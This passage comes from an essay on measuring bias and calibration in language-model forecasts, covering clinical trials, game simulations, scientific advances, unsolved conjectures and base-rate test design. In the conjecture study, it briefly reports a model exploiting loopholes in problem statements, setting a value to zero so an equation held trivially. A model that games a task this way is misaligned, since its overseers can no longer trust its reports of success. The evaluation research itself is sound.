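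A model may already have seen the answers to recent questions, because an outcome can become known long before the official report. In Fezzi's study, Claude gave the exact registry number for 66% of the trials whose results appeared in 2025 or later. It is safest to ask before anything has happened and then wait, or to ask about events in a simulation that nobody has written about.

### Signed errors of newer models

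Fezzi's study also gives average forecasts for models released in 2026. The signed errors below follow from those averages.

| Model | Average forecast of completion | Signed error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65.8% | −9.6 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 67.3% | −8.1 points |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 69.4% | −6.0 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | −4.0 points |

All four errors are negative, whereas those of Spiro's three older models were positive. The tester asked about completion, which is usually the better outcome, so these models showed neither optimism nor a bias towards answering "yes". But the trials were in their training data, and wrongly recalling that some had stopped could explain part of the shortfall. The difference from Spiro's results may come more from the questions than from the models' age.

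Simulations avoid the problem of models remembering outcomes. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) asked models to forecast quantities in the strategy game FreeCiv, including a value that the outcome had a 75% chance of staying at or below. Outcomes would exceed a calibrated model's value at most 25% of the time. In forecasts 150 turns ahead, they exceeded the models' values 55.8% of the time on average across 24 models. The models' values were also too low for old records of measles in the United States, where cases exceeded them 82.3% of the time at 20 weeks.

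These forecasts of high values were too low, which for measles means the models predicted too little disease. The models may have underestimated how much things can grow. Optimism could also explain the measles error, but not easily the same error in quantities from a game. The tendency to forecast too low is not universal, since the largest errors that Merrill and colleagues found in post-trained Llama models were overestimates of future infections.

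*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) tested four models' forecasts of matches whose results nobody could know in advance. Each model's favoured results came up more often than its probabilities implied. Favourites also did better than the bookmakers' odds suggested, so this may have been partly luck. Averaging the signed errors over every possible result would have missed the pattern, because the probabilities for a match add up to 100%. If the favourite's probability is too low, the other results' probabilities are too high by the same total, and the errors cancel.

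Many forecasting benchmarks report only scores that don't show whether forecasts were too high or too low. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six models 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. On questions that resolved after June 2025, four Claude models had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192, better than the roughly 0.216 from always answering with the overall share of "yes" outcomes. The paper doesn't report signed errors, but it gives the part of the Brier score that comes from poor calibration, which was 0.012 for Claude Opus. This is the average squared gap between forecasts and outcomes across groups of similar forecasts. The average gap can't be larger than the square root of that number, so the model's forecasts were at most about 11 percentage points too high or too low overall.

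### Asking about things that didn't happen

A tester can detect a lean towards "yes" by including questions whose right answer is "no". For *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a test from 4,760 scientific advances published between January 2024 and March 2026. They turned many of these advances into questions about whether somebody would achieve the result by a certain date, where the answer was "yes". They made other questions by altering details, for example by raising a threshold or adding a condition, and counted the answers to these as "no".

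Their bias index is a model's accuracy on the original questions minus its accuracy on the altered ones. A model that always answers "yes" gets every original question right and every altered one wrong, for an index of +1. One that always answers "no" has an index of −1. Since accuracy on the altered questions is the share of "no" answers, the formula can also be written as:

bias index = share of "yes" to originals + share of "yes" to altered questions − 1

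This resembles Skew, with "yes" answers in place of probabilities.

| Model | "Yes" to originals | "Yes" to altered questions | Bias index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 18% | 22% | −0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 19% | 23% | −0.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27% | 30% | −0.43 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 47% | 51% | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 | 64% | 60% | +0.24 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 93% | 91% | +0.84 |

Three models leaned towards "no", two towards "yes", and DeepSeek R1 was nearly balanced. Hasan and colleagues also found that the direction depends on the model. Only two models in the table, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3-70B, were also in OptimismBench's main comparison. Both had positive Skews there, but two models are too few to establish a link.

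More surprisingly, the alterations made little difference. Llama answered "yes" to almost everything, and four of the six models said "yes" slightly more often to the altered questions than to the originals. A tester using only the original questions would have measured 93% accuracy for Llama and 18% for GPT-OSS-20B, although both were close to guessing.

However, the altered questions are not negations of the originals, so a forecaster can answer "yes" to both or "no" to both without contradiction. One original question asked whether a method would show that certain compounds strengthen the pain relief from morphine and fentanyl without worsening their effects on breathing and the heart. GPT-5.4 said "no", partly because the claim was so narrow. The altered version asked whether the compounds would act in a similarly selective way, but without stronger or longer pain relief, and GPT-5.4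 said "yes". Both answers were wrong according to the answer key, but a broader claim is often more likely to come true.

The answer key for the altered questions is also uncertain. They count as "no" because the original paper's abstract doesn't support them, but nobody checked whether another paper did. For example, Wu and colleagues took a finding about metal catalysts and added the condition that the particles be smaller than 2 nanometres. The abstract doesn't mention that size, but the claim could still be true for particles that small. Some "yes" answers counted as errors may therefore be correct.

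Leaning towards "no" may also be sensible, because the original questions describe very specific findings that somebody happened to publish. But the questions seem to contain useful clues. In a study of 100 AI-related events, people with the same background information as GPT-4o answered 73% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o. The participants were told to skip events they recognised, although some may have vaguely remembered others.

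Wu and colleagues also asked when each advance would become public. All six models gave dates that were too late on average, by 9.5 months for GPT-5.4 and almost 36 months for GPT-4o. Even a calibrated forecaster would probably give late dates on this test, because it includes advances that came sooner than expected but leaves out any not published by March 2026. The errors therefore may not reflect pessimism about scientific progress.

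### Conjectures that a model expected to solve

Testers can also ask a model to forecast its own success at a task and then observe the outcome. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics. The model had to choose conjectures for which it estimated at least a 50% chance of finding a proof or disproof in one or two focused sessions. They asked for half to be little known and half moderately well known. On August 12, 2026, the model gave each conjecture a probability of success, and copies of it then worked on the problems until September 1 with access to the internet and computing tools.

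The researchers excluded eight problems that already had solutions, three that weren't clear true-or-false questions, and two whose statements contained a loophole that the model had exploited. In one of those two, the model chose a value of zero, which made an equation hold automatically. The model solved nine of the remaining 87 problems. Lean, a proof-checking language, verified the proofs, some of which assume standard geometric results.

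| Forecast | Problems | Average forecast | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |
| **All** | **87** | **61.7%** | **9 (10.3%)** |

The forecasts add up to about 54 expected solutions, so they were too high by an average of 51 percentage points. The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. The exclusions made little difference, since counting all 100 original entries gives 13 solutions and an average forecast of 62%.

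Solving nine open conjectures in three weeks is impressive, and it shows why a forecast about ability should be judged separately from the ability itself. Khaitan and colleagues found that the model often mistook a promising reduction for a nearly complete proof. It reduced the problem with the 90% forecast to a set of inequalities that it couldn't prove.

The question covered only success, so overclaiming could account for some of the error. The terms of the forecast were also loose, since the original list used a horizon of several weeks instead of one or two sessions, and the researchers don't specify how much effort each problem received. Neither issue seems likely to explain 45 missing solutions.

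### Good ranking with poor calibration

The model still tended to give higher forecasts to solved problems than to unsolved ones. Khaitan and colleagues measured this with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). If every solved problem is paired with every unsolved one, AUROC is the share of pairs in which the solved problem had the higher forecast, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one averages 0.5. The model scored 0.714 across 702 pairs, formed from nine solved and 78 unsolved problems.

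AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts. If the model had divided every probability by six, its average forecast would have been about right and its AUROC would still have been 0.714. A model that gave every problem a 10.3% chance would also have been right on average, but its AUROC would have been 0.5 and its forecasts would not have helped anyone choose where to start. A mathematician with limited time might well prefer the badly calibrated model, which solved four of the 17 problems it gave at least a 75% chance (24%), compared with five of the other 70 (7%).

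The evidence for this ranking is weak because there were only nine successes, and five of them came from two groups of closely related problems, where one idea led to several solutions. When the researchers kept related problems together and recalculated the AUROC on a slightly larger set of 92 problems, the 95% interval was 0.41 to 0.91, which includes the 0.5 expected from random ranking. The model may also have worked harder on the problems it rated highly, which would have made its forecasts partly self-fulfilling.

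Fezzi's cancer trials show the same separation with much more data. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash answered exactly 0% or 100% for 85% of the trials. Its AUROC was 0.767, so it could tell many of the completed and stopped trials apart. But its Brier score was 0.223, worse than the 0.193 from using the completion rate of older trials as the forecast for every trial. Fezzi then applied Platt scaling, which adjusts new forecasts using a curve fitted to past forecasts and outcomes. This improved the Brier score to 0.148 and hardly changed the AUROC, which was 0.755.

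Scaling can't add knowledge that the forecasts lack. GPT-5.5's AUROC was 0.65 on 136 trials that reached a final status after its training data ended, down from 0.84 on the main set with the patient numbers removed. Claude's fell from 0.90 to 0.72. The newer trials may have been harder to judge, but memory may also have improved the earlier scores. A good AUROC on past events is therefore as vulnerable to leakage as a good Brier score.

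### The effect of keeping only high forecasts

Khaitan and colleagues saw only the problems that the model had given at least a 50% chance of being solved. A calibrated forecaster would still look calibrated on this subset, because problems given a 60% chance would still be solved 60% of the time, and likewise for every other forecast of 50% or more.

A noisy forecaster can seem biased if only its high forecasts are tested, even if its average is right. Suppose each problem on a long list has a 30% chance of being solved, and the model gives 10% to a third of them, 30% to another third and 50% to the rest. Its average forecast is 30%, so it has no directional bias. A tester who keeps only forecasts of at least 50% will see an average forecast of 50% and a success rate of 30%, a signed error of +20 points, because the cutoff selects the cases in which noise pushed the forecast up.

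The model's selection of problems could, in principle, explain the entire 51-point gap. Suppose the problems it left out were just as solvable as those it listed, and it would have given each of them a 0% chance. Its average forecast across all the problems would then be right if it had considered about six for each one it listed, because 61.7% is about six times 10.3%. If the rejected problems were harder, as they would be if the model's ranking were useful, it would have needed to reject even more. Khaitan and colleagues don't report how many problems the model considered, so the experiment can't show how far off its forecasts would be on a random selection of conjectures.

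The request for 100 problems may have made matters worse. If the model would otherwise have rated only 30 conjectures above 50%, it could complete the list only by raising its forecasts for others. Almost half of the 87 forecasts were between 50% and 59%, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. A better design would give the model conjectures chosen by someone else and record all its forecasts, including the low ones.

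The error on the selected problems is still the relevant one for someone who uses the model to choose projects. A mathematician who attempts only the problems the model recommends will be disappointed about as often as the researchers were, whether the cause is a general bias or noise combined with selection.

### Would it help to tell the model its record?

Khaitan and colleagues didn't test the simplest remedy, which would be to tell the model that it solved 9 of 87 similar problems and then ask about new ones. This would turn an open question into one with a stated base rate, and models are good at repeating stated rates. On the original 87 problems, answering 10.3% every time would have improved the Brier score from 0.351 to 0.093, but the answers would no longer rank the problems by how likely they were to be solved.

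Ideally, the model would treat its record as a prior and still distinguish between problems. It could do this by lowering every forecast by the same amount on the log-odds scale, which preserves their order. For the 87 problems, a reduction of about 2.8 lowers the expected number of solutions from 54 to nine. A forecast of 52.5% becomes about 6%, and one of 82.5% becomes about 23%. These figures use the same outcomes they are meant to predict, so a fair test would need new problems.

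REHEARSE is probably the closest experiment. Showing models a record of their earlier quiz rounds only slightly reduced their calibration error. That record contained individual results, however, and a plain statement such as "you solved 10% of these" might have a stronger effect. In the urn game, models adjusted their trust in a reporter after seeing which reports were true, but a reporter's reliability is different from the model's own.

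Training a model on outcomes can work better than giving it an instruction. In *Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning* (2026), a model trained for the task had a Brier score of 0.079 and an ECE of 0.053, compared with 0.120 and 0.130 for GPT-5. It also did better than a forecast from historical data, which scored 0.095. But this doesn't show that a model would use its record equally well if it saw that record only in a prompt.

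A past rate also has to come from cases like the new ones. In Fezzi's data, 84.2% of the cancer trials that started by 2015 were completed, compared with 75.4% of those that started later. A model that copied the older rate would have overestimated completion of the later trials by almost nine points, an error about as large as Claude's underestimate. For the conjectures, the rate would be out of date as soon as a better model, or the same model with more time, attempted the next list.

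## Why matching stated rates does not rule out bias, and how to test for both

A past rate is useful only if it comes from cases like the new one. When a question states a rate, the tester has already chosen those cases. Otherwise, the model has to choose them, and its choices can be biased in one direction even if it copies every stated rate correctly.

### What the model has to supply

We can order the experiments by how much of the answer the model had to supply. In Cho and Koshiyama's control questions, it supplied nothing. In the urn game, it supplied one number, the reporter's reliability. For census tracts, it had to recall or guess a population figure. For exams, cancer trials and unsolved conjectures, it had to make the whole estimate.

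In log-odds, the error in an answer can have three parts:

error = error in the starting rate + error in the weight of the evidence + general shift

The general shift is the amount the model adds to every answer. If a question states the right rate and gives no other evidence, the first two parts are zero, so a correct answer shows that the general shift is zero too, at least on that question. The first two parts could still be large on other questions, because this question didn't measure them.

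Suppose a model is asked how likely a clothing shop is to make a profit from online sales in its first year, and 30% of similar shops do. If the model isn't given that rate, it might start from a 45% rate for small businesses in general, then double the odds because a few customers have asked for online ordering. It would answer 62%, which is 32 points too high. The same model could still answer 30% when given the rate.

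Philosophers call the choice of group the reference class problem. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) quotes Hans Reichenbach, who wrote in 1949 that an event may belong to many reference classes, "from which different probabilities will result". Small changes to a question can change the rate a lot. For forecasting questions drawn from one database of armed conflict, *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) lists a past rate of 23% for questions about any increase and 0%, after rounding, for questions about a tenfold spike.

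A wrong starting rate doesn't by itself explain sums above 100%. If a model used the same 45% starting rate for both questions in a complement pair, it would answer 45% and 55%, which sum to 100%. A positive Skew requires something that changes with the outcome named in the question. For example, the model's answer might reflect thriving online shops when the question is about success and abandoned ones when it is about failure. None of the experiments has tested this possible explanation directly.

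### Simpler explanations

Stated-rate questions are still useful because they rule out some simple explanations for biased answers, such as a misread scale. They also show that a model can write low numbers, since the controls include an investor who backs 10% of start-ups. But a model might copy a low number from the text and still avoid giving one as its own judgement of somebody's plans. If it never went below 20% on open questions, it would answer 20% and 90% for a pair whose true chances were 10% and 90%, a Skew of +10. Its Skew would be zero for a pair near 50%. Jev, the model that returns probabilities instead of text, showed the opposite pattern, with its largest excess near 50%.

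Arithmetic errors are harder to rule out, because the controls require very little arithmetic. In Jhang's problems about tests of known accuracy, a table gave all the figures, and every model's answers were close to correct. When Jhang put similar problems into prose, Qwen3-8B was off by 33 percentage points on average and GPT-4o-mini by 19, while gpt-oss-120b was off by less than one. The problems themselves also differed, and some models ran on a different service, so the format may not explain the whole change. Still, a model that copies rates and handles tables well may fail to update a rate given in a story. Arithmetic errors can't explain biased answers to open questions, which contain no figures to combine.

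The number of control questions also limits what a perfect score can show. Even if we treat the 15 questions as a random sample of stated-rate questions, a model that gets 5% of such questions wrong would have a 46% chance of answering all 15 correctly. A perfect score becomes unlikely only when the error rate is above about 18%.

### When the number supplied is not the answer

People's estimates tend to move towards a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. This is called anchoring. A model might similarly copy a stated rate simply because it is the only number available.

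Jhang tested this by giving models numbers 1.5 times too high or too low before asking factual questions. The prompt described each number either as the output of a random generator or as a figure from a reliable source. The anchoring index compares the two answers with the two anchors:

anchoring index = ln(answer after high anchor / answer after low anchor) / ln(high anchor / low anchor)

An index of 0 means that the anchors made no difference, and 1 means that the answers differed by as much as the anchors did. If the true figure is 100, the anchors are 150 and about 67, and answers of 110 and 92 would give an index of 0.22. With random numbers, Qwen3-8B had an index of about 0.95 and gpt-oss-120b had one of 0.04.

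How strongly gpt-oss-120b anchors depends heavily on whether it knows the answer. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) tested it with an anchoring index on which people score about 0.49. The model scored exactly 0 on general knowledge and between 0.90 and 1.01 on invented quantities. Bose notes that using the anchor may be rational when the prompt contains no other information. An open question about a shop falls between these two cases, because the model knows something about shops in general but little about that one. Bose didn't test questions where the model has this kind of partial knowledge.

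Whether a model follows an anchor may depend on its confidence as well as its knowledge. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Owusu and Feldman in which confidently wrong models could resist anchors, while unsure models followed them even when their own answers were accurate. Resisting an anchor is therefore not a sign that the model's original estimate was good.

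Evidence on whether reasoning reduces bias is mixed. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) found anchoring in most models, with milder effects in larger and reasoning models. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) gave seven models management decisions that tested for six biases. Only anchoring ran in the same direction as in people, and allowing more reasoning didn't reliably reduce the biases. But the models didn't always use the extra allowance. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, Claude Haiku 4.5 used 620 on average and GPT-5.1 used 118, so the study provides little evidence about much longer reasoning.

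Sometimes a model should consider the supplied number but not simply copy it. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) gave Qwen3-8B the records of intensive-care patients together with an earlier estimate of each patient's risk of needing a ventilator. When they changed the earlier estimate from 10% to 90% and kept the records fixed, the model's answers rose by 26 percentage points on average. Copying the estimate would have raised them by 80. We can't say how much the answers should have risen, because an earlier opinion about the same patient is not a base rate and may repeat information already in the record. Warning the model that the earlier estimate could be wrong slightly reduced the estimate's influence but also made the answers slightly less accurate.

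A market price is usually a better guide. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), most models stayed close to market prices given in the prompt but tended to stay below prices that implied near certainty. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) studied markets on whether companies would mention certain words in earnings calls, and found that forecasts were better calibrated when models treated the market probability as a baseline to evaluate. But when Yuan and colleagues added the current human forecast to their prompts, models became no better at updating after news. These results are compatible because the current forecast helps a model set the level of its own forecast but doesn't show which way the news should move it.

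### One shop, five versions

A better test would keep one scenario fixed and gradually add information about the rate. One of Cho and Koshiyama's scenarios suits this well. A neighbourhood clothing shop is considering online sales. The owner has basic computer skills and knows a little about social media, but has never run an online shop. A few regular customers have asked about ordering online. The question is whether online sales will make a profit in their first year.

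The rates in the table are invented, but a tester who wants to score every version should take them from real records.

| Version | Information added | Correct chance of a profit |
|---|---|---|
| No rate | None | Not in the text |
| Verbal hint | Most shops like this make no profit from online sales in the first year | Below 50% |
| Broader rate | 45% of all small businesses that start selling online make a profit in the first year | Not in the text |
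| Exact rate | 30% of clothing shops that fit this whole description make a profit in the first year | 30% |
| Exact rate and detail | As above, and this shop sold out in a trial week, as did 60% of the shops that went on to make a profit and 20% of the others | 56% |

The exact rate has to cover shops that fit the whole description. If it covered all clothing shops, the owner's inexperience and the customers' requests would still be evidence, and 30% might not be the right answer.

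The verbal hint sets only an upper limit. A hint such as "less likely than for most shops" would be even harder to score, because its meaning depends on the rate for other shops. Petridis and colleagues suggest studying such comparative language in future work.

The trial week has a likelihood ratio of 3, which raises the odds from 3:7 to 9:7, a probability of 56%. As in the graduate school example, ignoring the evidence would give 30% and ignoring the base rate would give 75%. Two more versions are worth adding, one with an uninformative detail and one with an unfavourable detail that has a ratio of 1/3. In Zeng and Zhang's study, strong signs of worsening raised the estimated risk by 45 points and strong signs of improvement lowered it by 26, but the two sets of signs may not have been equally informative. Using ratios of 3 and 1/3 avoids this problem.

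The broader-rate version needs a control for anchoring. In a separate copy, the tester can present 45 as the output of a random number generator. If the answers move towards 45 just as much, the model isn't responding to the relevance of the rate.

Each version needs separate questions about making a profit and not making one. Some scenarios should also name a bad event, such as the owner closing the online shop within a year. Otherwise, optimism would look the same as a preference for whatever the question states without a "not". For each pair, the tester can average the direct answer about the event and the chance implied by the answer about its negation, then subtract the true rate. If b is the lean towards good outcomes and n the preference for the plain statement, the errors are:

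good event: b + n

bad event: n − b

Half the difference between the two errors is b, and half their sum is n. If the errors are +8 points for making a profit and −4 for closing, b is 6 points and n is 2. This calculation assumes that both tendencies are equally strong in the two kinds of question, so a tester should use many events of each kind.

### What the answers would mean

Suppose the true rate for such shops is 30%, but only the last two versions include it. The table shows the average success estimates of four invented models.

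| | No rate | Verbal hint | Broader rate (45%) | Exact rate (30%) | Exact rate and detail (56%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 55% | 42% | 38% | 30% | 56% |
| Model B | 55% | 54% | 45% | 30% | 30% |
| Model C | 55% | 50% | 47% | 30% | 75% |
| Model D | 40% | 40% | 43% | 40% | 67% |

Models A, B and C all copy the exact rate when given it, but their estimates are 25 points too high without it. Model A starts from a poor estimate but uses new information well, so even a vague hint from a user could help it. Model B responds mainly to numbers it can copy. Model C shows base-rate neglect once it has something else to consider. Model D's estimates are too high by nearly the same amount in log-odds whenever it has a rate to use, and it is the only model whose bias a stated-rate question would reveal.

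For the shop, Model A might begin at 55% because it puts the base rate there, or because it puts the base rate at 30% and gives the customers' requests too much weight. To find out which, the tester can ask for the parts of the estimate. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) asked models for a prior, the probability of the evidence if the outcome was true and if it was false, and a posterior. They then compared that posterior with the one Bayes' rule gives from the model's other numbers. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) includes a prompt that asks for the historical frequency of similar events before the forecast. However, questions about the parts belong in separate conversations from the forecast, because asking them first can change the final answer, as the doctor-nurse experiment showed.

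Two models that state the same rate may still differ in how far new evidence moves their estimates. Li and colleagues gave nine open models the results of 64 coin tosses and measured the weight of the resulting estimate, expressed as a number of new tosses. The weight ranged from 20 to 53 when the models saw a list of the results, and from 9 to 151 when they saw a summary. If models treated shops like this, they might all say 30% after reading that 19 of 64 shops had made a profit. After reading that 12 of another 16 had done so, a model with a weight of 9 would say 59% and one with a weight of 151 would say 34%. The correct answer from the pooled figures is 39%. When three of the models reasoned first, they wrote out the counts and gave the tosses a weight of 58 to 67, close to the correct value of 64.

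### What to measure

Where the true rate is known, the tester should report both the absolute error and the signed error. The tester should also vary the exact rate, such as 10%, 30%, 50% and 70%, and fit a line to the answers in log-odds, because different errors can give the same answer at a single rate. With the exact rate alone, the correct line has a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. With the successful trial week, the slope is still 1 and the intercept is ln 3, or about 1.10. Given only an exact rate of 30%, a model with a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of 0 would answer about 40%, and so would a model with a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0.42. At 70%, the first would answer 60% and the second 78%. Answers of 0% and 100% have infinite log-odds, so Jhang replaced them with 0.5% and 99.5%.

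For each complement pair, the tester should report the sum of the two answers, which measures overclaiming. The tester should also report the average success estimate, which is 50 plus half the difference (success answer minus failure answer).

The tester should also count how often a model's answer exactly matches a percentage in the question. In Jhang's prose problems, 44% of Qwen3-8B's answers on the 0–100 scale did. A match is correct for the exact-rate version but suspicious for the broader-rate or trial-week version. But fewer matches don't necessarily mean better answers. When Jhang had four models answer on a scale from 0 to 13 instead of 0 to 100, exact matches fell from 31% to 1%, but the average error grew by about seven percentage points.

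Refusals need a separate count for each version. When one of Bose's experiments asked a model to divide points between groups, the model refused between 0% and 24% of the time, depending on the prompt. Bose's software at first treated these refusals as unreadable answers because it didn't recognise their curly apostrophes. For the shop, answers of exactly 50% should also have their own count, since they may be either real estimates or a way to avoid giving one.

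### How many questions are enough

The precision of an average depends on how much the scores vary and how many scenarios there are. GPT-5.4's Skew had a standard deviation of 7 points across 60 pairs, so the standard error of its average was 7/√60, or about 0.9. This gives a 95% interval of about ±1.8 points, which matches the published interval.

A tester can plan the number of scenarios with the formula:

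n = 7.85 × variance / (smallest error worth detecting)²

The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting an error of that size at the usual 5% false-alarm rate. With a standard deviation of 7, detecting an average Skew of about 2.5 points takes 60 pairs, and detecting 2 points takes about 96. GLM-4.7-flash had a standard deviation of about 12, so detecting 2 points in a model like that would take about 280 pairs.

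Testing against yes-or-no outcomes requires many more questions than testing against known rates, because a single outcome is always far from a moderate forecast. The variance of the signed error is the Brier score minus the square of the average signed error. If the variance is about 0.20, detecting an average error of 5 points takes 7.85 × 0.20 / 0.05², or roughly 630 questions. Detecting a 10-point error takes about 160 questions, and a 2-point error about 3,900. With known rates, about 32 scenarios would be enough to detect an average error of 5 points if the errors had a standard deviation of 10 points across scenarios.

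These figures assume that the questions are independent. Several conjectures that depend on one idea, or several shops affected by the same recession, provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. If the questions came in groups of five and the errors within each group had a correlation of 0.3, the tester would need 2.2 times as many questions, almost 1,400 instead of 630.

Repeating the same questions reduces the standard error much less than adding new scenarios. Suppose scenarios differ with a standard deviation of 7 points, and repeated answers to one scenario differ with a standard deviation of 5. Asking 60 scenarios once each gives a standard error of 1.1 points. Asking each one ten times lowers it only to 0.93, while asking 600 different scenarios once each lowers it to 0.35. Kraishan made 12,350 calls but treated the 30 scenarios as the independent units, and only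 five of them tested anchoring. Telling models to restate the numbers in the prompt before answering reduced anchoring in all five, but the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.057).

Before seeing any results, the tester should decide on the wording, how to treat answers of 50 and refusals, and the main measure. Jhang's *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) shows how many choices a tester otherwise has. Its anchoring test combined nine models, three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, giving 2,430 possible versions. Jhang published the main hypotheses in advance, along with the smallest effects that would matter. Of 45 planned tests, 11 confirmed an effect in some direction, and only one of those effects was clearly larger than the smallest that would matter.
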